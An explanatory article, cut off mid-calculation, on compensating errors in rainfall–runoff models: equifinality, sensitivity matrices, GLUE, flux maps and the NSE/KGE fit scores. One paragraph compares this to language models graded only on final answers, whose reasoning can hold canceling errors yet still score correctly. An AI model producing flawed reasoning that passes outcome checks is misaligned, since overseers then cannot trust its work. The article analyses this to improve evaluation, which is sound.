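# Detecting compensating internal errors in models that score well on outcome checks

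## What compensating errors are and why a good fit hides them

Compensating errors are two or more errors inside a model whose effects on the output cancel completely or nearly so. A model that contains them can match every observation its builders have and still misrepresent the real system. Hydrologists have worried about this for decades because they model whole river basins but can usually measure only the flow at the outlet. Climate scientists have the same problem on a larger scale. These errors matter because people use models to forecast conditions that have not yet occurred, and the errors may no longer cancel under those conditions.

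### Rainfall–runoff models

A rainfall–runoff model is a set of equations that calculates river flow from weather. It covers a catchment, the land that drains to one point on a river. Its inputs are rainfall and potential evaporation, the amount that would evaporate if water never ran short. The model tracks water in stores, which hydrologists often picture as buckets. The amount of water in a store is a state, and a flow into or out of a store is a flux. The equations calculate each flux from the current states and contain adjustable numbers called parameters. A parameter set is one complete choice of parameter values.

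GR4J, a widely used French rainfall-runoff model, has only four parameters. Le Moine, Andréassian and colleagues describe its structure in *How To Account For Groundwater Exchanges In Rainfall-Runoff Models?* Each day the model subtracts potential evaporation from rain. If rain is left over, part of it enters a soil store (a smaller part the fuller the store is) and the rest flows toward the river. If evaporative demand is left over, the model draws water out of the soil store. Of the water bound for the river, nine tenths pass through a second store that delays it and one tenth takes a quicker route. A final term moves water between the second store and the ground outside the catchment. Its size is X2(R/X3)^3.5, where R is the water in the second store, X3 is that store's capacity, and X2 is a parameter whose sign determines whether the catchment gains or loses water. The other two parameters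 are the capacity of the soil store and a time delay.

Nobody can look these values up. Instruments sample soil at a point or a plot, as Hrachowitz and Clark (2017), in *The complementary merits of competing modelling philosophies in hydrology*, explain, while a single bucket may stand for hundreds of square kilometres. Modellers therefore resort to calibration: they choose parameter values so that the output matches observations. The usual measure of the match is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE),

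NSE = 1 − Σ(Q_obs − Q_sim)² / Σ(Q_obs − mean Q_obs)²,

where Q_obs is observed flow, Q_sim is simulated flow, and the sums run over all the time steps. A perfect match scores 1, and a model no better than the observed mean scores 0. Only river flow enters the formula.

River flow dominates because it is easy to measure. A single gauge captures the combined effect of everything that happens upstream. No such gauge exists for evaporation from a whole landscape, so hydrologists have traditionally inferred it as rainfall minus river flow. Le Mesnil points out that this method assumes the catchment exchanges no water with its neighbours. Nobody can directly measure the groundwater that flows under a catchment boundary, according to Bouaziz, Weerts and colleagues (2018) in *Redressing the balance*, who add that streamflow is often the only calibration data available. Le Moine and colleagues quote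 the hydrologist Keith Beven as saying that measurement cannot close the water balance and that there is no way to check that a catchment is watertight. Modellers therefore fall back on an outcome check, which tests only the final output.

### Two errors that cancel

Suppose a catchment receives 1000 mm of rain a year and its river carries away 400 mm. Over many years, changes in storage average out, so flow equals rain minus evaporation minus deep leakage. In reality, 600 mm evaporates and nothing leaks. A calibrated model has 450 mm of evaporation and 150 mm of leakage, and its flow is also 400 mm because the two errors cancel. If rainfall drops to 800 mm while evaporation stays proportional to rain and leakage stays fixed, the real flow falls to 320 mm but the model predicts 290 mm.

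| mm per year | Rain | Evaporation | Deep leakage | River flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, calibration period | 1000 | 600 | 0 | 400 |
| Model, calibration period | 1000 | 450 | 150 | 400 |
| Truth, drier climate | 800 | 480 | 0 | 320 |
| Model, drier climate | 800 | 360 | 150 | 290 |

The model now underestimates the flow by 30 mm, about 9% of the true value, although its parameters have not changed. The evaporation error has shrunk with the rain, but the leakage error has not.

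The trade between evaporation and leakage also occurs in working models. In *Is inter-basin groundwater exchange required in rainfall–runoff models*, Hughes, Potter and Zhang (2015) found that calibrated GR4J models simulated a net loss of groundwater in 81% of 137 catchments in south-eastern Australia. The simulated loss averaged 46 mm a year, in a region where median runoff is only 155 mm. Yet there was hardly any sign of such losses in the rainfall, flow and potential evaporation records, and all but three catchments fell within reasonable limits for a watertight basin. Hughes and colleagues reason that if the losses are fictitious, the leakage term is substituting for evaporation. The losses may be real, though, since nobody had measured either flux and high evaporation makes a modest leak hard to detect in Australia.

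In the example, any evaporation and leakage that add up to 600 mm give the same flow, so 450 and 150 fit no better than any other such pair. Hydrologists call this equifinality, meaning that many parameter sets, or many model structures, fit the observations about equally well. Equifinality is easily confused with compensating errors, but it is a property of the whole set of models that fit, which may well include the true one (here, 600 mm of evaporation and no leakage), whereas compensating errors occur within a single model that is wrong internally.

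Le Moine and colleagues tested equifinality of structure on 102 French catchments. They let GR4J balance its water in four ways: by exchanging groundwater, or by rescaling the catchment's area, its rainfall or its potential evaporation. Each implies a quite different explanation of where the water goes. Yet median NSE ranged only from 0.81 to 0.83 in calibration, and from 0.65 to 0.67 on the half of each record held out for verification. Groundwater exchange scored highest, but they conceded that the margins might not be significant, so they had to choose on physical plausibility. The rainfall version, for instance, needed to cut recorded rain by about 9% on average, whereas rain gauges tend to catch too little. A later comparison on 1,040 catchments, *How can rainfall-runoff models handle intercatchment groundwater flows?*, again favoured representing the exchange explicitly.

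Calibrations that fit well but are wrong internally can matter to people who don't work with models. *Hydrologic simulation models that inform policy decisions are difficult to interpret correctly*, from the University of Illinois, describes a case in which researchers obtained 12 acceptable calibrations of a model of one Oklahoma watershed. When they coupled the model to a detailed groundwater model, only some of the 12 accounted properly for groundwater flow.

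### Random error, overfitting and structural error

Three other troubles can look like compensation from outside, and the remedies differ.

Random error is scatter in the observations, as when a gauge reads a little high one day and a little low the next. It averages out with more data of the same kind. But such data would not reveal the model's compensating errors in the example, because another fifty years with 1000 mm of rain would give 400 mm of flow in both reality and the model.

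Overfitting occurs when calibration tunes parameters to that scatter. The usual test is to hold back part of the record and score the model on it, since the noise there will be different. Compensating errors pass this test if the years held back resemble the years used for calibration. *Approaches to Highly Parameterized Inversion*, a US Geological Survey guide (Doherty, Hunt and Tonkin, 2010), formally separates the error in calibrated parameters into a part from measurement noise and a part from parameter combinations that the data do not constrain. Estimating more combinations reduces the second part but amplifies the first, so a modeller who guards strictly against overfitting may leave more room for undetected errors.

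Structural error lies in a model's equations, and no choice of parameter values removes it. It often triggers compensation. Bouaziz and colleagues studied a small headwater catchment of the river Semois at Sainte-Marie in Belgium, where fissured rock probably lets groundwater escape. A model with no leakage term still had parameter sets that passed their acceptance tests, several of which required an NSE of at least 0.7. Its evaporation was 590 mm a year, against 535 mm in a version with leakage. This is the reverse of the worked example, because here extra evaporation made up for the missing leakage. An annual flow total would not have revealed the error, but monthly flows showed some sign of it. The leak-free model overestimated monthly flow by 9 mm on average early in the year and underestimated it by 11 mm in October and November. Adding leakage cut these errors to 0.5 and 3 mm.

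Hughes and colleagues switched off groundwater exchange in the Australian models for 30 of their catchments, then recalibrated. GR4J then fitted worse, both in calibration and in the droughts used as a test. GR7J, a variant that has three more parameters and treats soil water and evaporation more flexibly, lost some fit in calibration but predicted the droughts as well as before. The most likely explanation is that GR4J's groundwater leak had been compensating for its rigid evaporation equation. If so, removing the false process without fixing the equation makes the model more realistic but lowers its score.

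### The sensitivity matrix

All this has a compact general form. Let θ be the parameter set, in the example θ = (e, l), where e is evaporation in a year with 1000 mm of rain and l is leakage, both in millimetres. In a year with rainfall P the flow is

Q = P − e(P/1000) − l.

If the parameters change by a small amount δθ, the output changes by about Jδθ. Here J is the sensitivity matrix, or Jacobian. It has one row for each observed output and one column for each parameter, and each entry is the change in that output per unit change in that parameter. In a 1000 mm year one extra millimetre of evaporation takes one millimetre from the river, and so does one of leakage. Thus J = (−1, −1). The model differs from the truth by δθ = (−150, +150), and

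Jδθ = (−1)(−150) + (−1)(150) = 0.

Errors compensate along directions like this one, where Jδθ is zero or close to it. Doherty and colleagues call the space of such directions the calibration null space. A modeller can add any combination of them to a calibrated parameter set and the model stays calibrated. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation, finds these directions by splitting parameter space into perpendicular directions and giving each a singular value, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to a step in that direction. In the example, the direction (1, 1) has a singular value of √2, and (1, −1) has a singular value of zero. Large models have many directions of the second kind. According to *Subspace methods*, a help page for PEST, a calibration program common in groundwater work, the null space usually has far more dimensions than the space the data can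 determine.

How close to zero is close enough depends on the quality of the measurements. If a year with 980 mm of rain is added to the record, J gains the row (−0.98, −1). The wrong model then misses that year's flow by 3 mm out of 392, a difference no hydrologist would trust a gauge to detect. A year with 800 mm of rain gives the row (−0.8, −1) and a miss of 30 mm. The arithmetic is exact in this model because flow depends linearly on e and l. As Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Think before you fit*, J changes with the parameter values in most models. The matrix therefore describes only the neighbourhood of one parameter set.

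Not every parameter error in the null space is a compensating error. A parameter with no influence on the output, such as a snowmelt rate where it never snows, also lies there, but it has nothing to compensate for. Structural error can also produce compensation outside the null space. If s is the error that wrong equations put into the output, the total error is about Jδθ + s, and calibration shrinks it by making Jδθ close to −s. At Sainte-Marie, the model omitted the leak and so left too much water for the river, and calibration removed the surplus by raising evaporation. Because evaporation alone strongly affects flow, it could appear well determined in an analysis of J even though its calibrated value is wrong.

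Suppose now that someone measures evaporation in the example. In a 1000 mm year the new output equals e, so J gains the row (1, 0):

J = [ −1  −1 ; 1  0 ], and Jδθ = (0, −150).

Flow still matches, but simulated evaporation is 150 mm below the measurement. Only δθ = 0 now gives zero in both rows, so the hidden direction is gone. Real measurements expose such errors less clearly. The two satellite-based evaporation estimates that Bouaziz and colleagues consulted differed by up to 150 mm a year, as much as the entire error in the example. The extra row also may not improve the score that modellers usually report. When Pelletier (2021) added groundwater levels to the calibration of a related model on 107 French catchments, they were unnecessary for streamflow performance but made the parameters more stable.

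A modeller can use the same algebra to work out when hidden errors are harmless. Each prediction has its own row of sensitivities, g, and the error shifts that prediction by gδθ. The shift is zero for flow in another 1000 mm year and −30 mm for flow in an 800 mm year. For the water lost to deep leakage, which matters to someone planning wells, it is the full 150 mm. Preston and colleagues warn that parameters that are unidentifiable and unimportant in the calibration setting can become critical when the model is used for prediction.

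### Right answers for the right reasons

Hydrologists describe this problem with a phrase from Kirchner (2006), *Getting the right answers for the right reasons*. Kirchner argues that a model with many adjustable parameters can be a "mathematical marionette" that matches the calibration data even if its premises are unrealistic, so a good match is poor evidence for the premises. Science advances by testing theories against data that could prove them wrong. Kirchner therefore asks for models with few enough parameters that they could fail, and for more comprehensive and incisive ways of testing them. Kirchner also calls for new field measurements and for governing equations developed for whole hillslopes and catchments, which may differ from those for a small block of soil.

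Klemeš had already made this complaint in 1986, when he objected to computerised models whose "cheaply arranged ability to fit data" passed for proof of soundness. Hrachowitz and Clark, surveying the field eleven years after Kirchner, still report that models which reproduce the flow they were trained on frequently fail to reproduce snow cover, groundwater or soil moisture, and often lose much of their accuracy outside the calibration period.

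Kirchner's call for fewer parameters is the contestable part of his argument. Doherty and colleagues advise nearly the opposite. They recommend keeping any detail that a prediction depends on, even if no data can constrain it, because deleting it hides the uncertainty without reducing it. The example supports both positions. Removing leakage from the model forces calibration to set evaporation at 600 mm, which is correct, but doing the same at Sainte-Marie makes the evaporation estimate too high. Cutting parameters helps if the process removed is really absent, and a flow record alone may not be enough to establish that.

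Ignoring compensating errors can also be reasonable. Someone forecasting next week's flow from a catchment with a steady climate may treat the model as a black box, and Preston and colleagues accept poorly determined parameters so long as the modeller can show that the intended predictions are insensitive to them. The modeller must show this separately, because a high NSE is not evidence of it.

Compensating errors can also occur in AI systems that are graded only on their final answers. A language model may write out many intermediate steps before it answers a mathematics problem, and two wrong steps can cancel. For example, a solution might count every case twice, later halve the total for no valid reason, and still end on the right number. Training that rewards correct final answers corresponds to calibration in hydrology. The analogy is imperfect because a hydrologist knows what the soil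 store is supposed to represent, whereas nobody assigned a meaning to most of the numbers inside a neural network.

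## Finding every parameter set that fits and comparing how each works inside

The sensitivity matrix describes only the parameter sets close to one that already fits. Distant sets may fit just as well, and to find them a modeller has to run the model with thousands or millions of parameter sets drawn from the whole plausible range. Hydrologists have worked this way since the 1970s. At first they mainly wanted to know how uncertain their flow predictions were. Much later, they began to systematically compare what happens inside the models that fit.

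### Why many models should fit

In general systems theory, the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy used the word "equifinality" for systems that reach the same end by different routes. Geomorphologists, who study landforms, have also long used it. Two similar valleys may have formed through quite different processes and histories, so their shape alone does not identify the cause. Keith Beven brought the word into hydrological modelling in a 1975 thesis. In *Prophecy, reality and uncertainty in distributed hydrological modelling* (1993), he made it a principle for judging models, under which modellers should keep all the acceptable parameter sets instead of looking for the one best set.

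The fullest defence came from Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*. Part of the case is empirical. When modellers sample widely, good fits turn up far from the optimum, and the optimum itself moves when they calibrate to a different stretch of the record. The rest is an argument that nobody should find this surprising. At each time step

observed flow = simulated flow + ε,

and ε is all the modeller sees of the model's error. Mistakes in the rainfall data, in the equations and in the flow measurement all go into it, and one number cannot be divided among them without strong assumptions. Where the data include internal states there is also the problem of commensurability, which is whether a measured quantity and the model variable of the same name are really the same thing at the same scale. A soil sample and a catchment-wide bucket, for example, are not.

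Calibration can therefore offset one error with another. In Beven's example, models often simulate too little flow when the ground is wetting up after a long dry spell. If calibration is allowed to adjust the rainfall, it can increase the rain in those storms. This improves the simulated flow but may leave too much water in the modelled soil, so calibration can then reduce the rain in later storms to remove the surplus. Both adjustments improve the fit, but they may have little to do with how much rain actually fell.

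More detailed models can also fit the data with many different parameter sets. Beven (2012), in *Causal models as multiple working hypotheses about environmental processes*, describes a paradox. A model meant for a changed climate should include every process that might matter then, but each process adds parameters that the modeller must calibrate, usually against the same data as before. A more realistic model therefore has more ways to fit. Even perfect equations would have this problem, because the modeller must run them with imperfect rainfall data and compare the results with imperfect flow data.

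In the manifesto, Beven calls it a delusion to hope that better measurements will eventually solve the problem for simulation, at least while hydrologists cannot confirm a catchment's water balance by measurement without large uncertainty. Beven accepts that real-time flood forecasters, who correct their models with each new observation, can reasonably aim for the best forecast without requiring the model to be realistic.

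### GLUE

In 1992 Beven and Andrew Binley published a procedure for working with many acceptable models, generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE). It grew out of earlier work by Hornberger and Spear, who sorted model runs into "behavioural" ones, which reproduce the observations acceptably, and the rest. The steps, as Vrugt, ter Braak and colleagues (2008), in *Equifinality of formal (DREAM) and informal (GLUE) Bayesian approaches in hydrologic modeling?*, set them out, come to this:

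1. Choose a plausible range for each parameter and draw a large number of parameter sets at random from those ranges.
2. Run the model with each set and score its fit.
3. Choose a threshold and discard every set that scores below it.
4. Rescale the scores of the surviving sets so that they add up to 1. These are the weights.
5. Attach each set's weight to its prediction.
6. Sort the predictions and read off the median and, usually, the 5% and 95% points.

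In the two-parameter catchment model from the worked example, suppose the modeller draws evaporation e between 300 and 700 mm and leakage l between 0 and 200 mm, and keeps every pair that puts the flow in a 1000 mm year within 20 mm of the observed 400. About one pair in ten meets this test, and in all of them e + l is between 580 and 620 mm. With equal weights, their predictions for the 800 mm year run from 264 to 336 mm, with a median of 300 and a 5–95% interval of roughly 275 to 325. That interval contains the true value, 320, whereas the single calibrated model predicted 290 with no indication that it might be wrong.

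Of that interval's 72 mm width, 32 mm comes from the 20 mm tolerance and 40 mm from the trade-off between evaporation and leakage. The modeller's initial range for leakage, not the data, limits this trade-off. If that range had stopped at 100 mm, the lowest prediction would have been 284 mm instead of 264 mm, with no new observation to justify the change. GLUE therefore explores compensation only within the starting ranges.

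The user chooses the score in step 2. Common choices are NSE and the inverse error variance, L = (σ²)^−T, where σ² is the variance of the model's errors and T is a number the user picks. With T = 0, all surviving sets get equal weight, and as T grows, the best set gets nearly all of it. The user also has to choose the threshold in step 3, because scores usually range from good to bad without a gap. In a 1985 study, Hornberger and colleagues declared the top 30% of runs behavioural.

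The method is popular largely because it is simple. It needs no change to the model's code, and the runs are independent, so they can be split across as many computers as are available. But Vrugt and colleagues note that uniform sampling over wide ranges can yield only a handful of good parameter sets even after billions of runs.

### Limits of acceptability

An NSE threshold gives a modeller no reason to stop at 0.7 and not at 0.6. Beven proposed in the manifesto to replace it with limits of acceptability, which are error bounds derived from what the modeller knows about the data. A parameter set survives only if

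Q_min(t) < Q_sim(t) < Q_max(t)

for every observation. The bounds allow for measurement error and for any mismatch in scale between the measured and modelled quantity. They need not be symmetrical. Inside them a set can earn more weight the closer it comes to the observation, for instance on a triangular scale that falls to zero at both bounds. Outside them its weight is exactly zero. A Gaussian error curve never quite reaches zero, so with it a poor model becomes very unlikely but nobody ever formally rejects it.

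The modeller must fix the bounds before running the model, as Beven insists in *On hypothesis testing in hydrology*. Otherwise, the modeller could look at the results and widen the bounds until something passes.

The idea is older than its use in hydrology. In 1968 the geophysicist Frank Press tested five million randomly generated models of the Earth's interior against 97 periods of free oscillation, seismic travel times, and the planet's mass and moment of inertia. The standard model of the time failed these tests, but six of the random models passed. Press discarded three of the six as implausible.

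Sometimes no parameter set passes. In 1996 Parkin and colleagues tested a distributed catchment model, and every parameter set they tried failed 10 of 13 limits. Van Straten and Keesman, who modelled algae in the Dutch Lake Veluwe, had to widen their limits by 50% before any run of their simplest model passed. Beven reports a later case in which modellers ran SWAT, a widely used model of water and pollutants, five million times for Newby Beck, a 12.5 km² catchment in Cumbria. They compared the runs with measured flow and phosphorus loads, and had to stretch the limits by a factor of 5.3 to retain the best 1,001.

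If every parameter set is rejected, either something is wrong with the equations, the input data or the limits, or the sampling missed a small region of good parameter sets, but the rejection alone doesn't show which. Beven still considers this result more instructive than success, because it directs attention to the days that no run could reproduce. The modeller can then get better data, change the equations, or widen the limits and defend that decision openly. How wide the limits can be depends on the model's purpose. Beven would probably accept a model that stays within twice the estimated observation error, but he doubts that one outside ten times the error is of any use.

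Bad data can lead a modeller to reject a useful model or keep a misleading one. Beven considers wrongful rejection worse, because nobody returns to a rejected model, whereas further tests should eventually expose a bad one that was kept. But further tests of the same kind will not expose compensating errors. In the worked example, tightening the tolerance from 20 mm to 1 mm still leaves leakage anywhere between 0 and 200 mm, and the predictions for the dry year still spread over about 42 mm. The manifesto acknowledges that if errors in the rainfall data and in the parameters compensate during calibration, the combination stays in the behavioural set.

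### The quarrel with formal statistics

Many statisticians thought GLUE was bad statistics. Two parameter sets illustrate their complaint, one with an NSE of 0.800 and another with 0.796, whose error variance is 2% larger. With T = 1, GLUE gives the better set 1.02 times the weight of the other, whether the record covers one year or ten. A formal Bayesian analysis instead starts from a statistical model of the errors. If daily errors are independent and Gaussian with constant variance, the likelihood is proportional to (σ²)^(−n/2), where σ² is the error variance and n is the number of days. The better set is then 37 times as likely as the other after one year and about 5 × 10^15 times as likely after ten.

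Mantovan and Todini (2006), in *Hydrological forecasting uncertainty assessment*, called GLUE incoherent. Martina and Mantovan (2007) restated the criticism, saying that GLUE fails to extract information efficiently from the observations. Ten years of data should reduce uncertainty more than one year does, but they don't when T is fixed.

Stedinger, Vogel and colleagues (2008), in *Appraisal of the generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) method*, tested GLUE on a rainfall–runoff model so simple that calibrating it is a linear regression, for which textbooks give the exact uncertainty. GLUE with the customary informal scores generally failed to reproduce that uncertainty. They concluded that an arbitrary score produces arbitrary results that have no place in scientific work. They also pointed out that most GLUE studies report the spread of the models' average predictions but not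 the scatter of observations around them, so there is no reason to expect 90% of future observations to fall within a 90% interval. GLUE gave correct intervals when they used a statistically valid likelihood.

Beven had already conceded part of this. According to the manifesto, every behavioural model could lie on the same side of every observation and still be within the limits, so the interval would contain no observations. Beven did not regard that as a failure, because the interval describes the acceptable models and does not guarantee anything about future measurements. A reservoir manager who sees "90%" on a chart will probably still read it as a guarantee.

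Beven, Smith and Freer replied to Mantovan and Todini twice, in *Comment on "Hydrological forecasting uncertainty assessment"* (2007) and the longer *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?* (2008). Both replies argue that formal Bayesian analysis is a special case of GLUE, suitable for a modeller willing to make very strong assumptions about the errors. The formulas above give a small example of this, since setting T = n/2 turns the informal score into the Gaussian likelihood. In the longer reply, Beven and colleagues also slightly changed Mantovan and Todini's hypothetical example so that the assumed error model was no longer correct. The Bayesian method then gave parameter estimates that were sharply defined but wrong.

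That result matters because hydrological errors are rarely independent. A model that is too low today is usually too low tomorrow, so 3,650 days of record contain far fewer than 3,650 independent pieces of evidence, and odds of 5 × 10^15 between two nearly identical fits are absurd. Statisticians reply that this is a reason to improve the error model. Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia (2012), in *Reply to comment by K. Beven et al.*, describe the proper practice as a cycle of stating the assumptions about the errors, fitting the model, checking the remaining errors against the assumptions, and revising. They ask what a GLUE user could check in the same way, and whether NSE assumes less than the crudest Gaussian model. In their view, limits of acceptability are also error models, with uniform or triangular shapes instead of the Gaussian, and users still apply them to each time step as though neighbouring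 errors were independent.

Vrugt and colleagues ran GLUE and a formal Bayesian method on HYMOD, a simple catchment model, and found that the two could give very similar estimates of the total uncertainty in streamflow. They still preferred the formal method because it tries to separate errors in rainfall, parameters and equations. It does this by estimating a correction factor for each storm's rainfall. Beven had warned about this kind of adjustment, because a correction factor can compensate for a fault in the equations as easily as a fault in the rain gauge.

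The statisticians are right that a weight needs a justification and that an interval nobody can check against later observations is of limited use. But the equations of catchment models are always wrong to some degree, and Beven is right that a precise answer from a wrong error model is worse than a vague one. The disagreement matters less for finding compensating errors than its strength suggests. If every year has 1000 mm of rain, the likelihood in the worked example depends only on e + l, whichever formula the modeller uses, and more data narrow the band of acceptable pairs without shortening it. The choice of formula begins to matter when the weather varies slightly. A year with 980 mm of rain separates the true model from the wrong one by 3 mm of flow, and a formal likelihood will add up such differences over many years until it clearly favours one model. Adding them up is justified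 if the gauge's errors are independent, but not if the curve that converts water level into flow is off by 3 mm in slightly drier years.

### Flux maps

An ordinary GLUE study shows how much the predictions of acceptable models differ, but not how differently the models work inside. In *Equifinality and Flux Mapping*, Khatami, Peel and colleagues (2019) set out to compare the models' internal workings directly. They note that hydrologists usually discuss equifinality in terms of parameters or model structure, and list four other places where it arises: the choice of score, the initial and boundary conditions, the input data, and the internal fluxes. They were most interested in the fluxes because these, unlike most parameters, represent physical processes.

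Their rainfall–runoff model, SIMHYD, has seven parameters and works in daily steps. Water can reach the river through three fluxes. The first, infiltration excess, is rain that falls faster than the soil can absorb it. The second combines interflow, which moves sideways through the soil, with runoff from saturated ground. The third, baseflow, is the slow release of groundwater. For each run, Khatami and colleagues totalled each flux over the whole simulation, divided it by the total flow, and plotted the three shares as one point in a triangle. A point at a corner means that all the water took one route, and a point in the centre means equal shares. The triangle with all its points is a flux map.

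They began with 222 Australian catchments with little human disturbance, calibrated SIMHYD to each by running an automatic search 20 times, and kept the 53 where the best NSE was at least 0.75, so they studied only places where the model does well. For each catchment they then drew a million parameter sets, spread evenly over the allowed ranges. In trials, the best of a million sets generally came within 3% of the NSE from the automatic search, which they took as a sign that the sample was large enough. They used eight thresholds, from 99% down to 80% of the best NSE, to avoid relying on a single one.

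The maps fell into four classes, which Khatami and colleagues illustrate with one catchment each, plus an extreme case of the fourth.

| Class and catchment | Best NSE | Sets within 5% of best | Sources of the simulated flow in those sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, Dombakup Brook | 0.75 | 252 | Nearly all baseflow |
| II, Albert River | 0.75 | 592 | Baseflow 45–90%, the rest almost all interflow and saturation excess |
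| III, Bremer River | 0.78 | 3,644 | From almost 95% interflow and saturation excess to almost 80% baseflow; infiltration excess up to about 15% |
| IV, Kandanga Creek | 0.75 | 1,270 | Each of the three shares varies by 50 percentage points or more |
| IV, extreme, Carmila Creek | about 0.81 | 69,090 | Almost any combination |

When the threshold dropped to 85% of the best NSE, the Dombakup Brook map stayed compact, with at most about 20% of the flow from interflow and saturation excess. The Kandanga Creek map filled almost the entire triangle.

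In Carmila Creek, an 84 km² catchment in Queensland, only 287 of the million parameter sets came within 1% of the best NSE, yet they covered about a quarter of the map. A modeller who accepted only scores close to the best SIMHYD can achieve there would still not know how the water reaches the river. A small sample doesn't explain the spread, because Dombakup Brook had a similar number of acceptable sets, 252, under a looser threshold, and they lay close together. A poor fit doesn't explain it either, because Carmila Creek had the highest NSE of the five catchments. The first four catchments differ little in size, rainfall or the fraction of rain that becomes flow, so a modeller could hardly have guessed from those figures which catchment's acceptable sets would lie close together.

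The ambiguity is even greater than the maps show. Two runs that send 60% of the water through the ground over the whole record appear as the same point, although one may send it mainly in winter and the other after every storm.

### Why parameter histograms did not reveal this

Modellers who use GLUE commonly plot a histogram of each parameter over the accepted sets. A narrow histogram suggests that the data determine the parameter, and a flat one suggests that they don't. Khatami and colleagues drew these plots for the four example catchments. The histograms for Bremer River and Kandanga Creek were almost identical for six of the seven parameters, though the flux maps were very different. The histograms did differ for the seventh, SUB, which controls interflow and saturation excess, but even that difference was a poor guide to the fluxes, because baseflow could supply anything from none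 to all of the flow in both catchments.

This happens because parameters interact. A flux usually depends on several parameters at once, and a histogram of one parameter doesn't show which values occur together. Take a flux equal to a + b, with a and b both between 0 and 1. In one catchment, every accepted set pairs a high a with a low b, so that a + b is always 1. In another, the accepted sets pair high with high and low with low, and the flux ranges from 0 to 2. The histograms of a and b can be flat in both catchments, even though the flux is fixed in the first and nearly unconstrained in the second.

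In the leakage example, the flow record ties leakage closely to evaporation, but the histogram of l over the accepted pairs doesn't show this, because it is exactly as flat as it was before the data were used. A plot of e against l would show the band, but with seven parameters there are 21 such pairs to plot, and a flux may depend on three or more parameters together. Calculating the fluxes avoids this problem because the model combines the parameters when it computes them. It also reduces seven dimensions to two, since the three shares add up to 1. The method needs fluxes with known meanings, which equally accurate neural networks do not provide.

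### Ambiguity and error

A wide flux map establishes that compensating errors are present. The water of the Bremer River reached the channel by one mix of routes, which corresponds to a single unknown point on the map. If one accepted parameter set sends almost 95% of the flow through interflow and saturation excess, and another sends almost 80% through baseflow, at least one of them is badly wrong about the routes. Since both reproduce the river's flow about equally well, the wrong one sends too much water along one route and too little along another, and the two errors cancel at the outlet.

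The map does not show which set is wrong. Khatami and colleagues warn against trusting the points with the highest NSE. They cite Ebel and Loague (2006), who ran a detailed catchment model under five assumptions about initial and boundary conditions. NSE for river flow ranged from 0.66 to 0.82. Ebel and Loague then compared simulated and measured water pressure in the soil at three locations. Only one version had a positive NSE for pressure, and it scored 0.76 on flow, below the best version's 0.82.

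The true point may lie outside the cloud. Every run uses SIMHYD's equations, and if those are wrong for a catchment, all the acceptable sets may be wrong too. A compact map such as the one for Dombakup Brook is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. It may mean that the flow record is enough to identify baseflow as the source, or that SIMHYD can produce that pattern of flow in only one way while the catchment produces it in another. Khatami and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of a map's shape comes from the catchment and how much from the model. They suggest treating "mostly baseflow" as a hypothesis to test on models with different structures. Agreement among those models would be some evidence for the hypothesis, though weaker if they all use the same equations.

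A map also shows only the fluxes the modeller plots. The three runoff shares don't measure evaporation, so a run that evaporates too much rain and one that evaporates too little could occupy the same point. Khatami and colleagues note that modellers can map evaporation or any other flux in the same way, and they recommend a set of two-way scatterplots for more than three fluxes. Sampling becomes the harder problem as models grow. A million random parameter sets were enough for seven parameters, but for models with many more, Khatami and colleagues advise directed search instead of random sampling. A large climate model takes so long to run that, when Beven wrote the manifesto, most modelling groups could complete only a few runs.

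The modeller needs evidence from outside the flow record to rule out any part of the cloud. Khatami and colleagues suggest measuring surface runoff, soil moisture, the river's salt load, and isotopes that help identify where the water came from. A flux map helps the modeller choose among these. At Bremer River, an independent estimate of baseflow would eliminate a large share of the acceptable parameter sets. At Dombakup Brook, it would eliminate either few of them or nearly all. If it eliminated nearly all, the modeller would first suspect SIMHYD's equations.

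## How a single score lets errors cancel over time

GLUE and flux maps both rely on a score that reduces years of daily flows to one number, and errors can cancel in that reduction as well as inside the model. At Sainte-Marie, for example, errors in the monthly flows canceled out in the annual total. A fit score's formula determines whether the score reflects such errors.

### What NSE and KGE measure

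Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, showed that NSE mixes three properties of a simulation:

- r, the correlation between simulated and observed flow, which reflects timing and shape;
- α = σ_sim/σ_obs, the ratio of the standard deviations, which compares how widely the flows vary;
- β = μ_sim/μ_obs, the ratio of the means, which compares the total volumes.

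A perfect simulation has a value of 1 for each. The mean squared error (MSE) splits exactly into a term for each property:

MSE = 2σ_sim σ_obs(1 − r) + (σ_sim − σ_obs)² + (μ_sim − μ_obs)².

Since NSE equals 1 − MSE/σ_obs², it follows that

NSE = 2αr − α² − β_n² = r² − (α − r)² − β_n²,

where β_n = (μ_sim − μ_obs)/σ_obs is the error in the mean, measured in standard deviations of the observed flow.

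The second form shows that, for a given correlation, NSE is highest when α equals r, which is always below 1 in practice. Calibration to NSE therefore tends to produce flows that vary too little, with flood peaks that are too low. Errors in volume also reduce NSE very little in rivers with highly variable flow. If the standard deviation of the flow is twice the mean, simulating 20% too much water lowers NSE by only 0.01.

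Gupta and colleagues proposed an alternative, the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE). It treats r, α and β as coordinates and measures the distance from the ideal point, where all three equal 1:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²].

They calibrated a simple rainfall–runoff model to 49 Austrian basins, once with NSE and once with KGE. The correlations were almost the same either way, but α came within 10% of its ideal value in only 18% of the basins with NSE and in all of them with KGE. On the Zaya River, switching to KGE improved every component: r went from 0.714 to 0.733, α from 0.871 to 1.026, and β from 1.019 to 1.001. Yet NSE fell from 0.484 to 0.452.

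Very different simulations can also have the same NSE. Two models with r = 0.9 and the correct mean both score 0.77 if one's flows vary 30% too little (α = 0.7) and the other's vary 10% too much (α = 1.1). Gupta and colleagues therefore reject a common assumption in work on equifinality, that models with the same NSE are indistinguishable. Their objection applies to flux maps whose points passed an NSE threshold. Checking r, α and β as well might remove some of the spread in these maps, and it requires no new measurements.

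### When the worse simulation scores higher

KGE has a weakness of its own, which Cinkus, Mazzilli and colleagues (2023), in *When best is the enemy of good*, demonstrated with an artificial record of two successive floods. Simulation A makes the first flood 25% too small and the second 20% too large. Simulation B also makes the first flood 25% too small but gets the second exactly right. B is plainly better, since the two differ only in the second flood. But the components that Cinkus and colleagues report give

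KGE(A) = 1 − √(0.04² + 0.01² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.95,

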